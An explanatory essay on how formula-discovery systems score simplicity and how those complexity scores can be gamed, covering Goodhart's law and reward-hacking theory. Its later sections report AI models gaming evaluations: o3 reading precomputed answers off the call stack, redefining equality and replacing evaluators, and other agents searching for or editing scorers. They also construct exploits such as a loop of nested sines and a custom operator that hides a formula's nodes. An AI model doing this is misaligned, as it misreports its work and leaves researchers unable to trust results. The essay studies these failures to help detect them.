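# How AI systems can game the complexity scores of the formulas they discover

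## How formula-discovery systems are scored for simplicity

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that searches for an explicit formula to fit a set of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in an equation that somebody has already chosen, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression searches for the equation itself. A neural network can fit almost anything, but it has too many adjustable numbers for anyone to read a law from them. Scientists searched for formulas by hand long before there were computers. Kepler found his third law of planetary motion in thirty years of Tycho Brahe's observations, and Planck fitted his radiation law to data without deriving it from first principles. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, treats both as early symbolic regression. Symbolic regression programs date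 from the 1970s and 1980s, and some recent ones use large language models to propose the formulas.

Most of these systems use a program, the scorer, to rate a formula on how closely it fits the data and how simple it is. The scorer measures simplicity with a complexity score, and a lower score means a simpler formula. People often take a short, accurate formula as a sign that the system has found a law, which is a mistake if the formula looks short only because the scorer does not count some of its complexity.

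### From measurements to formulas

A search program usually represents a formula as an expression tree, which it can take apart and reassemble. The tree has operators at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. *MMSR* (2024) gives the example y = 4.2·x₂ + sin(x₁), whose tree has the plus sign at the top. One branch leads to a multiplication sign with 4.2 and x₂ below it, and the other leads to sin with x₁ below it, for a total of six nodes. The program must build every formula from the base grammar, a fixed list of operators and symbols that the user supplies.

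PySR, the open-source program that Cranmer describes, works by evolution. By default it keeps 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each and starts them off with random trees of three nodes, such as 3.2 + x₁. It draws a small random group from a population, usually picks the best formula, and makes a changed copy, for example by swapping one operator for another, inserting a node, or cutting off a branch. Occasionally it crosses two formulas by exchanging branches. After many rounds it simplifies the algebra and runs a numerical optimiser over the constants, because even a formula with the right structure fits badly if its constants are wrong.

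Systems based on language models replace the random changes with suggestions from the model. *MOT-SR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pipeline. The model receives a description of the problem and some of the better formulas so far, then writes a new formula with gaps for the constants, which an optimiser fills in.

Either way the search turns up thousands of candidates, and accuracy and simplicity usually pull in opposite directions, since an extra term nearly always improves the fit a little. One formula dominates another if its error and its complexity are both no greater and at least one of them is smaller; this is the definition in *DeSyR* (2026). The formulas that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. PySR builds its front by keeping the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. An older approach adds the two marks together,

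cost = error + β · complexity,

where β sets the price of one unit of complexity. *DeepPySR* (2026) uses this sum during the search and still returns a Pareto front at the end.

Somebody then has to pick a formula from the front. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) compares three ways to do it: take the most accurate formula, take the simplest, or take the "knee", the point where the curve of error against complexity bends. PySR offers a rule of its own, which *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) applies. It gives each formula on the front the score

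−log(errorᵢ / errorᵢ₋₁) / (complexityᵢ − complexityᵢ₋₁),

which is the drop in log error per added unit of complexity. Take an invented front with a 9-node formula at an error of 0.04, an 11-node formula at 0.0004 and a 13-node formula at 0.00039. The 11-node formula scores about 2.3 and the 13-node formula about 0.01, so the rule picks the one with 11 nodes.

How simplicity is scored affects which formulas are published. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a study of heavy-ion collisions, the physicists selected their equations from 25 independent PySR runs. When candidates had a similar R² (the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for), the physicists favoured the simpler one.

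### A damped oscillation as the example

A weight on a spring swings back and forth and slowly comes to rest. Suppose an instrument reads its position at 100 evenly spaced times x and stores each reading in 10 bits, that is, as one of 1,024 levels. The readings follow

y = a·exp(b·x)·cos(c·x).

Here a is the size of the first swing, b is a negative number that says how fast the swinging dies away, and c says how fast the weight oscillates. The case is a constructed one, small enough to count by hand. Its expression tree, with one node per line, looks like this:

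```
×
├── ×
│   ├── a
│   └── exp
│       └── ×
│           ├── b
│           └── x
└── cos
    └── ×
        ├── c
        └── x
```

The formula has 11 nodes, made up of four multiplication signs, one exp, one cos, three fitted constants, and two occurrences of x. This count can be checked by the rule in *Scalable Neural Symbolic Regression using Control Variables* (2023) that twice the number of two-input operators plus the number of one-input operators equals the number of nodes minus one. Here, 2·4 + 2 = 10, which matches 11 − 1.

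### The common complexity scores

The node count is the number of operators, variables and constants in the expression tree. It is PySR's default complexity score and probably the one readers will see most often. Every node counts equally, so a minus sign adds as much to the score as a cosine.

A weighted node count assigns a weight to each kind of node and adds up the weights of all the nodes in a formula. Cranmer lets users set the weights because he considers simplicity to depend on the reader. A dilogarithm (a special function that turns up in particle physics) looks ordinary to a particle physicist but very odd to someone who works on fluids. Weights can also reflect hardware. In *SymbolNet*, Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues (2024) put formulas onto programmable chips, where a tangent may take many more clock cycles than a sine. The two can take the same number of cycles if the chip uses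 lookup tables, and the researchers keep equal weights because they have no better general rule.

The number of fitted constants ignores the structure and counts only the numbers that the optimiser adjusted to the data. Some scorers report it separately, and some fold it into a sum. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026), on rules for restocking goods, does both. Its combined score is

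nodes + depth + 2·(fitted constants) + 1.5·(nonlinear operators),

where depth is the number of nodes on the longest path from top to bottom.

To compute the sum of subtree sizes, a system counts each node together with everything below it, then adds up the results. This counts each node once for itself and once for every node above it, so nesting raises the score. The measure takes almost no computation. But like the plain node count, it depends only on the shape of the tree, as *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) points out. Scores that weigh nesting by its effect on the function take more computation.

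The table below gives the scores for the damped oscillation. The weights in the second row are invented, and the last row treats exp and cos as the nonlinear operators.

| Score | Formula | Damped oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | N = number of nodes | 11 |
| Weighted node count | sum of w(v) over all nodes v, with weight 3 for exp and cos and 1 for the rest | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| Fitted constants | K = number of adjusted constants | 3 |
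| Sum of subtree sizes | sum of N(v) over all nodes v, where N(v) counts v and all nodes below it | 36 |
| Combined score | N + depth + 2K + 1.5·(nonlinear operators) | 11 + 5 + 6 + 3 = 25 |

Each of these numbers depends on how the formula is represented as well as on the function itself. If the tree groups the same product as a·(exp(b·x)·cos(c·x)), the sum of subtree sizes rises from 36 to 39. Tsoi and colleagues count nodes with a software library that stores a product of several factors as a single multiplication node, so the damped oscillation has 10 nodes.

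Which of two models counts as simpler can also depend on the score. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) built image models that first extract a few readable quantities and then compute the answer from them with formulas, and they reported several complexity scores for these models. On one task, their model with three linear formulas averaged 24.0 nodes in total, and their model with one freely searched formula averaged 16.4. The order reverses under the sum of subtree sizes, which averaged 57.0 for the linear model and 83.2 for the searched one, because the searched formula nests more deeply. The searched formulas varied a great deal between runs, so the reversal in the averages may not hold for individual runs.

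### Counting the nodes of Python code

Language models write code more readily than expression trees, so many systems let them write each formula as a Python function. In MOT-SR, Wang and colleagues do not restrict the model to a fixed list of operators, so there is no ready-made expression tree to count. Their scorer uses Python's own parser to convert the function into a syntax tree, then counts the nodes.

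The result is related to the formula's node count but differs from it because Python's parser creates separate nodes for the name of the mathematics library, for the lookup of sin inside it, and for marking that a variable is being read rather than written. By a hand count, np.sin(x) has 7 parser nodes and 2 expression-tree nodes, while x + y has 6 and 3. The damped oscillation has 28 parser nodes, not counting the lines that define the function around it.

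The authors acknowledge this bias against function calls but defend the method because the search evaluates thousands of candidates, and converting each one into an expression tree would slow it down. To test how much the shortcut affects the results, they took nearly 400,000 pairs of candidate formulas from their search logs and compared which formula in each pair was simpler by the parser count and by the expression tree. Excluding ties, the two measures disagreed on about 5% of pairs. The shortcut looks adequate for sorting the candidates that this particular search produced.

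### Why simplicity counts as evidence

Part of the reason is practical, since people have to read the result. Cranmer observes that scientists often adopt an equation that balances accuracy and simplicity over the most accurate one available. The preference also has a philosophical tradition behind it, which Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, summarise as a liking for explanations that combine parsimony with scope, meaning few principles that account for many observations. A node count measures parsimony but not scope.

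The most important statistical reason here is that a short formula that fits many points is unlikely to do so by accident. The damped oscillation shows how unlikely. Suppose the base grammar has ten symbols: four arithmetic signs, exp, log, sin, cos, x, and a placeholder for a constant. Listing a tree's nodes in a fixed order gives a string of symbols, so there are at most 10¹¹ formulas with 11 nodes. Three constants of 10 bits each raise that limit to about 10²⁰.

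The 100 readings contain 1,000 bits in total, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible records. Even if a formula counts as a fit whenever every reading falls within a band of 16 of the 1,024 possible levels, all the 11-node formulas together fit fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ of those records. If the readings were random noise, the search would have essentially no chance of finding an 11-node formula that fits them.

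Longer formulas lose this protection gradually. The longest target in the AI Feynman benchmark, a standard test set of physics equations, has 40 nodes, and Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, calculate about 1.4×10³² ways to fill in the labels on that one tree. They give the figure to explain why the search is hard. Converted to bits it is about 107, still far below the 1,000 bits of the readings. But with ten symbols and the same 16-level band, the possible strings become numerous enough to cover every record at a length of about 180 symbols, and from there on the argument gives a good fit no weight at all. (Description length, the number of bits it takes to write down a formula, its constants and the errors it leaves, turns this kind of counting into a score.)

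The calculation holds only if the ten symbols were fixed before the data came in and the three constants carry only 10 bits each. A new symbol designed to fit the data, or a constant with hundreds of digits, invalidates the calculation and can still leave the node count at 11 or below.

### Goodhart's law and gaming

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once the authorities relied on them to manage the economy.

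Complexity scores are already targets in this sense. Researchers use them to rank whole systems. *GESR* (2026) compares methods by their average node count on problems where all of them reach an R² above 0.999, so the ranking depends only on brevity. Researchers can also use the count to train the system that writes the formulas. In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model during the search with a reward for accuracy minus a penalty proportional to the parser's node count, so each update makes low-count code more likely. PySR's selection rule divides by the increase in complexity from one formula to the next. If the 11-node formula in the invented front above were counted as 10 nodes, its score would double from 2.3 to 4.6 with no change in its fit.

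Gaming means lowering a formula's complexity score without making the formula simpler. Honest simplification also lowers the score, but it does so by removing redundant parts. For example, adding x to the damped oscillation and subtracting it again raises the node count from 11 to 15, and deleting the two redundant terms returns it to 11. Storing a product as a single node lowers the count from 11 to 10 but removes nothing from the formula, so the lower count does not indicate a simpler law. This convention is harmless when it applies to every formula, but it becomes gaming when it applies to one formula and not to those it is compared with.

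This is also why the 5% disagreement in the MOT-SR logs calls for caution. It describes only the formulas that one search produced. Stronger selection on the parser count would tend to favour candidates with a low count but a large expression tree, so the share of misleading comparisons could grow. An evolutionary search that always keeps the candidate with the lower count can cause this even if nobody intends it.

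## What changes when the system can read its score

An evolutionary search can drift towards formulas whose complexity its scorer undercounts, even if it has no representation of how the scorer works. If a language model's prompt explains how the scorer counts complexity, the model can predict which formulas will score as short before trying any. Having this information affects how quickly a system finds a loophole, and some loopholes are practically out of reach without it.

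### Four levels of knowledge

The lowest level is blind selection, as in genetic programming, the family of evolutionary methods that includes PySR. Suppose such a search scores the damped oscillation by the sum of subtree sizes, which depends on how the tree groups the same product. A random change will eventually produce the grouping with the lower score, and selection will tend to keep it. Tricks that need several changes at once are much harder for such a search to find, because every intermediate formula has to score well enough to survive.

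A system that receives numerical feedback can use the scores of its earlier formulas to choose the next one. If 3.2 + x and 3.2174096 + x both receive a complexity score of 3, a language model can infer from those two evaluations that extra digits don't raise the score. The system can also learn from feedback which part of a combined score is easiest to improve. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, warns that the system may concentrate on one sub-score in a weighted sum and ignore the others, but does not report how often this happens.

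If the prompt describes the score, the model doesn't need those experiments. Given a sentence such as "complexity is the number of nodes in the Python syntax tree", it can combine the rule with what it has learned about Python and write a formula that exploits the gap on its first attempt. Entrants to Parameter Golf, a contest to build language models under a fixed size limit, could plan in the same way from the published rules.

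Access to the scorer's code also exposes its mistakes. The code might skip a kind of node that its programmer forgot, or return a complexity of zero after an error, and a description of the score would probably mention neither. If a formula runs as Python code in the same process as the scorer, it may also be able to search that process for answers, or replace the scoring function so that the complexity score no longer depends on the formula.

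### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. Their account starts from a goal and a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Here the goal is a simple formula and the proxy is the complexity score.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Likewise, the formula with the lowest parser count in a large batch is probably fairly simple, but it also tends to use notation that happens to lower the parser's count.

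In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* considers this harder to anticipate, because the behaviour can change sharply as the system scales up. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, describe a case from a search by language-model agents for programs that solve large logic puzzles. One proxy fitted curves to a program's solving times to predict how long it would take at 2,000 variables. The system had tested one program only up to 320 variables, but the proxy ranked it second because its times on those small puzzles lay almost perfectly on a favourable curve. A ranking that combined 42 proxies put the same program 172nd out of 414. Such a mistake could arise without any agent aiming for it. When the researchers used the proxy alone to guide two new searches, one still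 produced the fastest program in the study, while the other made little progress.

In causal Goodhart, a proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to predict how good an answer is, uses answer length as its example. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length yields longer answers of no better quality. For formulas, brevity is the corresponding proxy. Many known physical laws are short in standard notation, but giving a long expression a one-letter name shortens it without making it a law.

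Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a system actively manipulates the proxy. The 2022 study says its results are unlikely to cover this form because its models were not powerful enough for such strategies, and it warns that later models might be. Blind selection can produce the other three forms but not this one, because a system needs some information about the score before it can plan how to manipulate it.

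The damage from optimising a proxy depends on how far the proxy can be from the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the distribution of this discrepancy is critical, especially its tail, which describes how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Long tails make the strong form more likely. Their theorem suggests why knowledge of the score matters, although it is not about formulas. Hard selection on a scorer's node count mostly wastes effort if the scorer can miss only a few nodes, but if some rare formulas can hide thousands, it may pick exactly those. A random search rarely finds such formulas, whereas a model that knows how the score works may be able to write one at the first attempt.

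### When a proxy can be hacked

Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a mathematical definition of a hackable proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They work with reward functions, which assign numbers to an agent's actions, and with policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the proxy reward under policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

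J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the real result worse. One such pair is enough to fail the test, which is why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as particularly strict. If the goal is a small expression tree, the parser count in MOT-SR fails even on ordinary candidates, because the two measures sometimes rank a pair of formulas in opposite orders.

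The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every sufficiently small variation of it. The set of all stationary policies (those whose choice depends only on the current state) meets this condition in any environment. If neither reward is trivial (a trivial reward gives every policy the same value), the two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order.

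This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step always raises one reward and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room to take that step.

An invented example with three formulas shows what this means for a complexity score. Lower is better in both rows.

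| | Formula A | Formula B | Formula C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True complexity | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Complexity score | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The score puts the three formulas in the right order, so a system that always outputs the same formula cannot hack it. But a system that mixes formulas can. One that outputs A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time has an average score of 3.7 and an average true complexity of 16. If it switches to always outputting B, the score falls to 2 while the true complexity rises to 20. To be safe against every such mixture, the score would have to equal the true complexity up to a change of scale and starting point.

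The outlook is better for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues in corrected form. For any finite set of policies whose action frequencies do not all lie on one line, and for any true reward, there is a proxy that cannot be hacked and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem gives no reason to think that the node count is such a proxy.

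*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is clearly too restrictive, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward passes. The objection is fair if the aim is to choose among usable scores. Nearly every practical complexity score is hackable somewhere, and the theorem does not measure how hard the bad cases are to find. Skalse and colleagues point out that some bad cases may not matter, since a good learning algorithm is unlikely to learn policies with a low proxy reward. But this does not rule out formulas built to hide their complexity, because they get very good scores.

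### What agents have done when they could reach the scorer

The best-known comparison comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR looked for cheating by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on two collections of tasks. It found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out to roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

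METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could see the entire scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks. Seeing the code would make the function easier to bypass and might also prompt the model to consider doing so. But the comparison is not controlled, since the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

The researchers also searched for cheating differently in the two collections. On RE-Bench, they inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1, they had another model flag suspicious runs for human review. They tried both methods on one set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases, the flagging model alone found two more, and the high-score check alone found one. The figures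 for o3 could therefore be substantial underestimates, and part of the gap between the collections may come from the difference in detection methods.

With access to the scorer on a task that rewarded fast code, o3 wrote a program that traced back through the call stack, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the running time. In another case, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison with its output came out as equal. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

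After o3 produced the plan to return the precomputed answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered no every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the task. The researchers then added one of four instructions to the prompt of another task and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. METR notes that its tests give the model no reward, so o3 probably learned the behaviour in training and carried it over. Knowing about a scorer might therefore matter less for a model that had not learned to exploit scorers.

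ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) better isolates the effect of access. The benchmark alters the tests of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any solution that passes must have violated the instructions. It also varies the models' access to the tests while keeping the tasks the same. Cheating fell sharply when the tests were hidden.

A newer benchmark, SpecBench, compares results on visible and hidden tests. Its 30 tasks range from small parsers to operating-system kernels, according to The Brief's summary of the research, *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026). Every leading model did about as well as possible on the visible tests but systematically failed hidden ones that simulate real use. Many of the failures were subtle bugs, so the gap does not measure deliberate cheating alone. In one of the clear exploits, a model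 wrote a 2,900-line hash table that stored the answers to the test cases.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports the case closest to formula discovery. Language models improved algorithms step by step on five tasks. In one of them, CloudCast, the algorithm must plan data transfers between cloud providers as cheaply as possible, and its score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. The researchers read the programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash had written and found that some did not solve the planning problem with the information provided. One program searched the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment, for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use the evaluator it found to test several plans and keep the best.

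The names are generic, so the model may have guessed them from how evaluators are usually written. If a model's program runs where it can find the scorer, the model may not need to have read the scorer's code to game the score.

Genuine algorithms reached a score of about 0.01, or a cost of about $99, while hacked ones typically scored above 0.015, or a cost below about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore removed every result above 0.015. This filter misses hacks with lower scores, so a program that cheated to reach 0.012 would pass. The researchers do not report how many programs cheated.

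In preliminary experiments for the logic-puzzle study, which had fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues also saw agents modify the evaluation scripts and pick out favourable results. They give no counts for these either. For the main experiments, they limited which parts of the system each agent could change.

All of these cases involve scores for correctness or performance. Models could be more likely to game complexity scores, because they can often lower the count without breaking a rule. Overwriting an evaluator is plainly cheating, but a model that picks a notation with a low node count may be doing what the prompt asked for. METR found it surprisingly ambiguous what should count as cheating even on programming tasks, and it is probably harder to decide for formulas.

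### What the MOT-SR comparison can and cannot establish

The 5% disagreement between parser count and expression-tree size in MOT-SR comes from a search that seems to have had little opportunity to exploit it. The system uses one language model to propose a strategy and another to write equations. In the example prompts that Wang and colleagues print for an oscillator task, the strategy model receives six figures for each earlier equation, none of which is code length: two error scores, the evaluation time, the overall accuracy, the gap between the two errors, and an efficiency figure. The equation writer receives the resulting advice, along with an analysis of the data and an earlier equation to improve.

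The system therefore gets numerical feedback on accuracy, but apparently not on code length. Length affects which equations survive but is not among the reported scores. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024. They appear to have had no information about how the scorer counted length.

A formula written to separate the two measures can look quite different from the equations in such a search log. Take this constructed example:

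```
y = x
for i in range(50):
    y = np.sin(y + x)
```

By a hand count, these three lines have 26 parser nodes. The damped oscillation has 28, so the loop is simpler by this measure. Written out as one formula, however, the loop is 50 nested sines, and its expression tree has 151 nodes, compared with 11 for the damped oscillation. Changing 50 to 5,000 increases the expression tree to 15,001 nodes but leaves the parser count at 26, because Python's parser stores any whole number as a single node. MOT-SR has no fixed list of permitted functions, so it might well allow a loop like this.

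Such a formula would barely change an average over pairs. Suppose a search log contains 900 ordinary candidates, which form 404,550 pairs, and the two measures disagree on 5% of them. Adding one formula whose low parser count is misleading in every comparison creates 900 new pairs, all of them wrong, but raises the overall disagreement only to about 5.2%. Yet if the formula also fits the data well, it could be the one the search reports.

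Wang and colleagues also checked whether the parser's extra complexity penalty for function calls kept sines and cosines out of their results. The system still found compact equations with these terms. That check addresses the risk that the scorer gives a legitimate formula too high a complexity score. Gaming depends on the opposite error, where a formula's score is lower than it should be.

No published experiment appears to have told an equation-discovery system how its complexity score works and then measured how much complexity the system hid. The existing evidence is attacks on other kinds of scorer, together with proofs that nearly any imperfect proxy can be gamed. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one model the same datasets at each of the four levels of knowledge, select formulas by the parser count, then rewrite each winning formula in the base grammar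 and recount its nodes. If the difference between the two counts grew with the model's knowledge of the score, that would be evidence of hiding. If the data came from known laws, the researchers would also know how long the formula for each dataset is when no complexity is hidden.

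## Folding structure into custom operators

Suppose the system that found the damped oscillation, with its 11 nodes, may also add an operator to the base grammar, and it adds

g(x) = a·exp(b·x)·cos(c·x),

with the fitted values of a, b and c written into the definition. It can then report the law as y = g(x), which has two nodes, g and x, and makes exactly the same predictions. An operator like g, which stands for a longer expression and counts as one symbol, is a custom operator.

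Every score introduced earlier goes down. The table assumes that g has a weight of 1 and is missing from the scorer's list of nonlinear operators, as it would be if nobody had updated the settings.

| Score | Written out | As g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Node count | 11 | 2 |
| Weighted node count | 15 | 2 |
| Fitted constants | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 36 | 3 |
| Combined score | 25 | 4 |

The fitted constants vanish because the scorer looks for them in the expression tree, and they now sit in the definition.

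Folding does not reduce the number of formulas the system can choose from. The definition can still be any of up to 10¹¹ strings of 11 symbols, and its three 10-bit constants can still take about 10⁹ combinations of values. A reader who takes the two nodes at face value would count only about a hundred formulas, since ten symbols give 10² strings of length two. For the damped oscillation, the fit is still strong evidence. But a 200-node definition also produces a two-node law with the same score, and its fit is worthless as evidence because there are enough 200-node formulas to fit any record.

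### Custom operators in existing tools

PySR users can define an operator in one line of code. According to *Operators*, a page of PySR's documentation, it can be almost any function in the programming language Julia that takes one or two numbers and returns one. One example on the page is x²·y under a single name. According to PySR's *API Reference*, each operator adds 1 to a formula's complexity unless the user sets another value, so this function has 3 nodes under its custom name and 5 when written out.

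The user supplies the operators before the run, and the search does not add its own. The numbers inside a definition stay fixed, so getting y = g(x) takes two runs, one to find the formula and its constants and another with the result loaded as an operator. A researcher would have little reason to do this, but a language-model agent would if it writes the PySR settings itself and its reward rises as the node count falls.

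The user can correct the score with the complexity_of_operators setting. Assigning g a complexity of 10 gives g(x) the correct score of 11. But with a fixed complexity, the score is too low for longer arguments, because the definition of g uses its argument twice. If u is an expression with m nodes, g(u) has 9 + 2m nodes when written out and scores only 10 + m. The two agree at m = 1, but at m = 21 the true count is 51 and the score is 31. The user can correct this by giving PySR a custom function that computes the complexity of the whole expression.

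The custom operators in published settings look harmless. SymTorch's *API Reference* shows that the library, which applies symbolic regression to parts of neural networks, gives exp and sin a complexity of 3 by default. It lists no complexity for its custom operator inv(x) = 1/x, so inv gets PySR's default of 1, and 1/x scores 2 while exp(x) scores 4. SymTorch's default operators don't include division, and inv seems to be there to supply it. A page of example settings, *pysr configs*, defines gauss(x) = exp(−x·x). At the default complexity, gauss(x) has 2 nodes, compared with 6 when built from the other operators in the same settings. Bell curves are common in data, so gauss is a sensible building block, but node counts from that search are not comparable with those from a search without it.

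Some programs create building blocks while they search. Xu, Liu and Sun (2024), in *Reinforcement Symbolic Regression Machine*, describe one called RSRM. It multiplies out its best formulas so far into sums and counts how often each term appears. It then holds a frequent term fixed as A and searches only for the rest, f(x), in one of three forms: A + f(x), A·f(x) or A raised to the power f(x). To find exp(x²) + x⁴ + x³ + 0.5·log(x), for example, it might first search for f(x) in exp(x²) + f(x), then in exp(x²) + x⁴ + x³ + f(x), where only the logarithm term is left to find.

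RSRM rates each candidate with the reward

0.99^l / (1 + √(sum of squared errors)),

where l is the number of nodes in the expression tree. The definition leaves open whether l includes the nodes of A. In the example, the full formula has 17 nodes and the last missing piece has 4. The discount for length would be about 16% if A counts and about 4% if it does not.

The building blocks help the search. On Livermore, a collection of 22 test formulas, Xu and colleagues recovered the right formula in 97.95% of runs with them and 80.45% without. For sin(x²)·cos(x) − 2, the rate was 100% with them and 6% without. These successes are genuine, because a run counts only if its output matches the known formula exactly. Real measurements have no known formula to compare with, so an uncounted A could make a long result look short.

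*Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* notes that another system, LaSR, keeps a library of learned concepts written in words. These concepts can guide the search, but they are not operators and do not appear in the expression tree, so they cannot lower a formula's node count the way g does.

### No vocabulary is neutral

Forbidding custom operators would still leave abbreviations in the formulas, because many ordinary operators are abbreviations too. A tangent is a sine divided by a cosine, and x³ is x·x·x. Mathematicians gave these expressions short names because they needed them often, and a formula's node count depends partly on those choices.

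A recent discovery shows how much depends on them. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, introduced the operator

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y).

Together with the constant 1, it can build everything on a scientific calculator, including arithmetic, roots, trigonometric functions and π. The exponential is eml(x, 1), because ln(1) = 0. The natural logarithm takes three steps:

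eml(1, x) = e − ln(x)

eml(eml(1, x), 1) = exp(e − ln(x)) = eᵉ/x

eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)) = e − ln(eᵉ/x) = ln(x)

The last line has 7 nodes: three copies of eml, three 1s and x. Multiplication takes 17 nodes in the shortest version Odrzywołek found by exhaustive search, and 41 in the version his automatic translator produces. The table uses the shortest versions he found, and the last row is a hand count.

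| Function | Ordinary node count | Node count with eml and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | 2 | 3 |
| ln(x) | 2 | 7 |
| exp(x) − ln(y) | 5 | 3 |
| x − y | 3 | 11 |
| x·y | 3 | 17 |
| x + y | 3 | 19 |
| e − ln(exp(x) − ln(y)) | 8 | 5 |

In ordinary notation, x·y is much simpler than the expression in the last row, but with eml it is more complex. The damped oscillation would need dozens of nodes for its four multiplications alone.

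The vocabulary also affects which formulas a search can find. Odrzywołek trained trees of eml operators to recover known functions from data, starting from random weights. He succeeded in every run at depth 2, about a quarter of runs at depths 3 and 4, fewer than 1% at depth 5, and none of 448 at depth 6. Multiplication needs a tree of depth 8, so this method would probably miss a plain product while finding some nested logarithms easily.

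In *Algebraic structure behind Odrzywołek's EML operator*, Stachowiak (2026) shows that the 7 nodes for ln(x) reflect how the operator is built rather than how complex the logarithm is. He considers a family of operators that apply some function to x and its inverse to y, then combine the results with an operation like subtraction. The same construction recovers the inverse function in 7 nodes, whatever the function is. With cos(x) − arccos(y), for example, arccos takes 7 nodes. That operator can also produce 2xy, but Stachowiak finds no way to get from there to xy, because it offers no division to remove the factor of 2.

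The word "all" in Odrzywołek's title has caused a dispute. He defines it by a list of 36 constants, variables, functions and operations. Smith, in *Not all elementary functions can be expressed with exp-minus-log*, accepts the result for that list, given some adjustments to the usual logarithm, but points out that the standard definition of "elementary" is broader and includes the roots of any polynomial. Smith argues that eml cannot express the roots of the general fifth-degree equation, for reasons related to the classical proof that no formula in radicals solves it. The two claims are compatible because they concern different sets of functions. Weisstein, in *EML Operator*, avoids the problem by describing the result as covering a fixed scientific-calculator basis.

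### A predicate that swallows a theory

Philosophers ran into the same problem with laws of nature. David Lewis held that the laws are the regularities in whichever true theory best balances simplicity and strength, meaning how much the theory tells us about the world. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he showed how this account could be trivialised. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that is true of exactly the things in worlds where the theory holds. The sentence "everything is F" is then true in exactly those worlds, so it is as strong as the original theory. It is also very short, because F hides the theory's complexity in a single predicate, as g hides the complexity of the damped oscillation in a single operator.

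Lewis responded by allowing only predicates for natural properties as basic terms. Natural properties are those that mark real similarities between things. Mass and charge plausibly qualify, but F does not. Before measuring the simplicity of "everything is F", we would have to translate it into natural terms, which would make it as long as the original theory.

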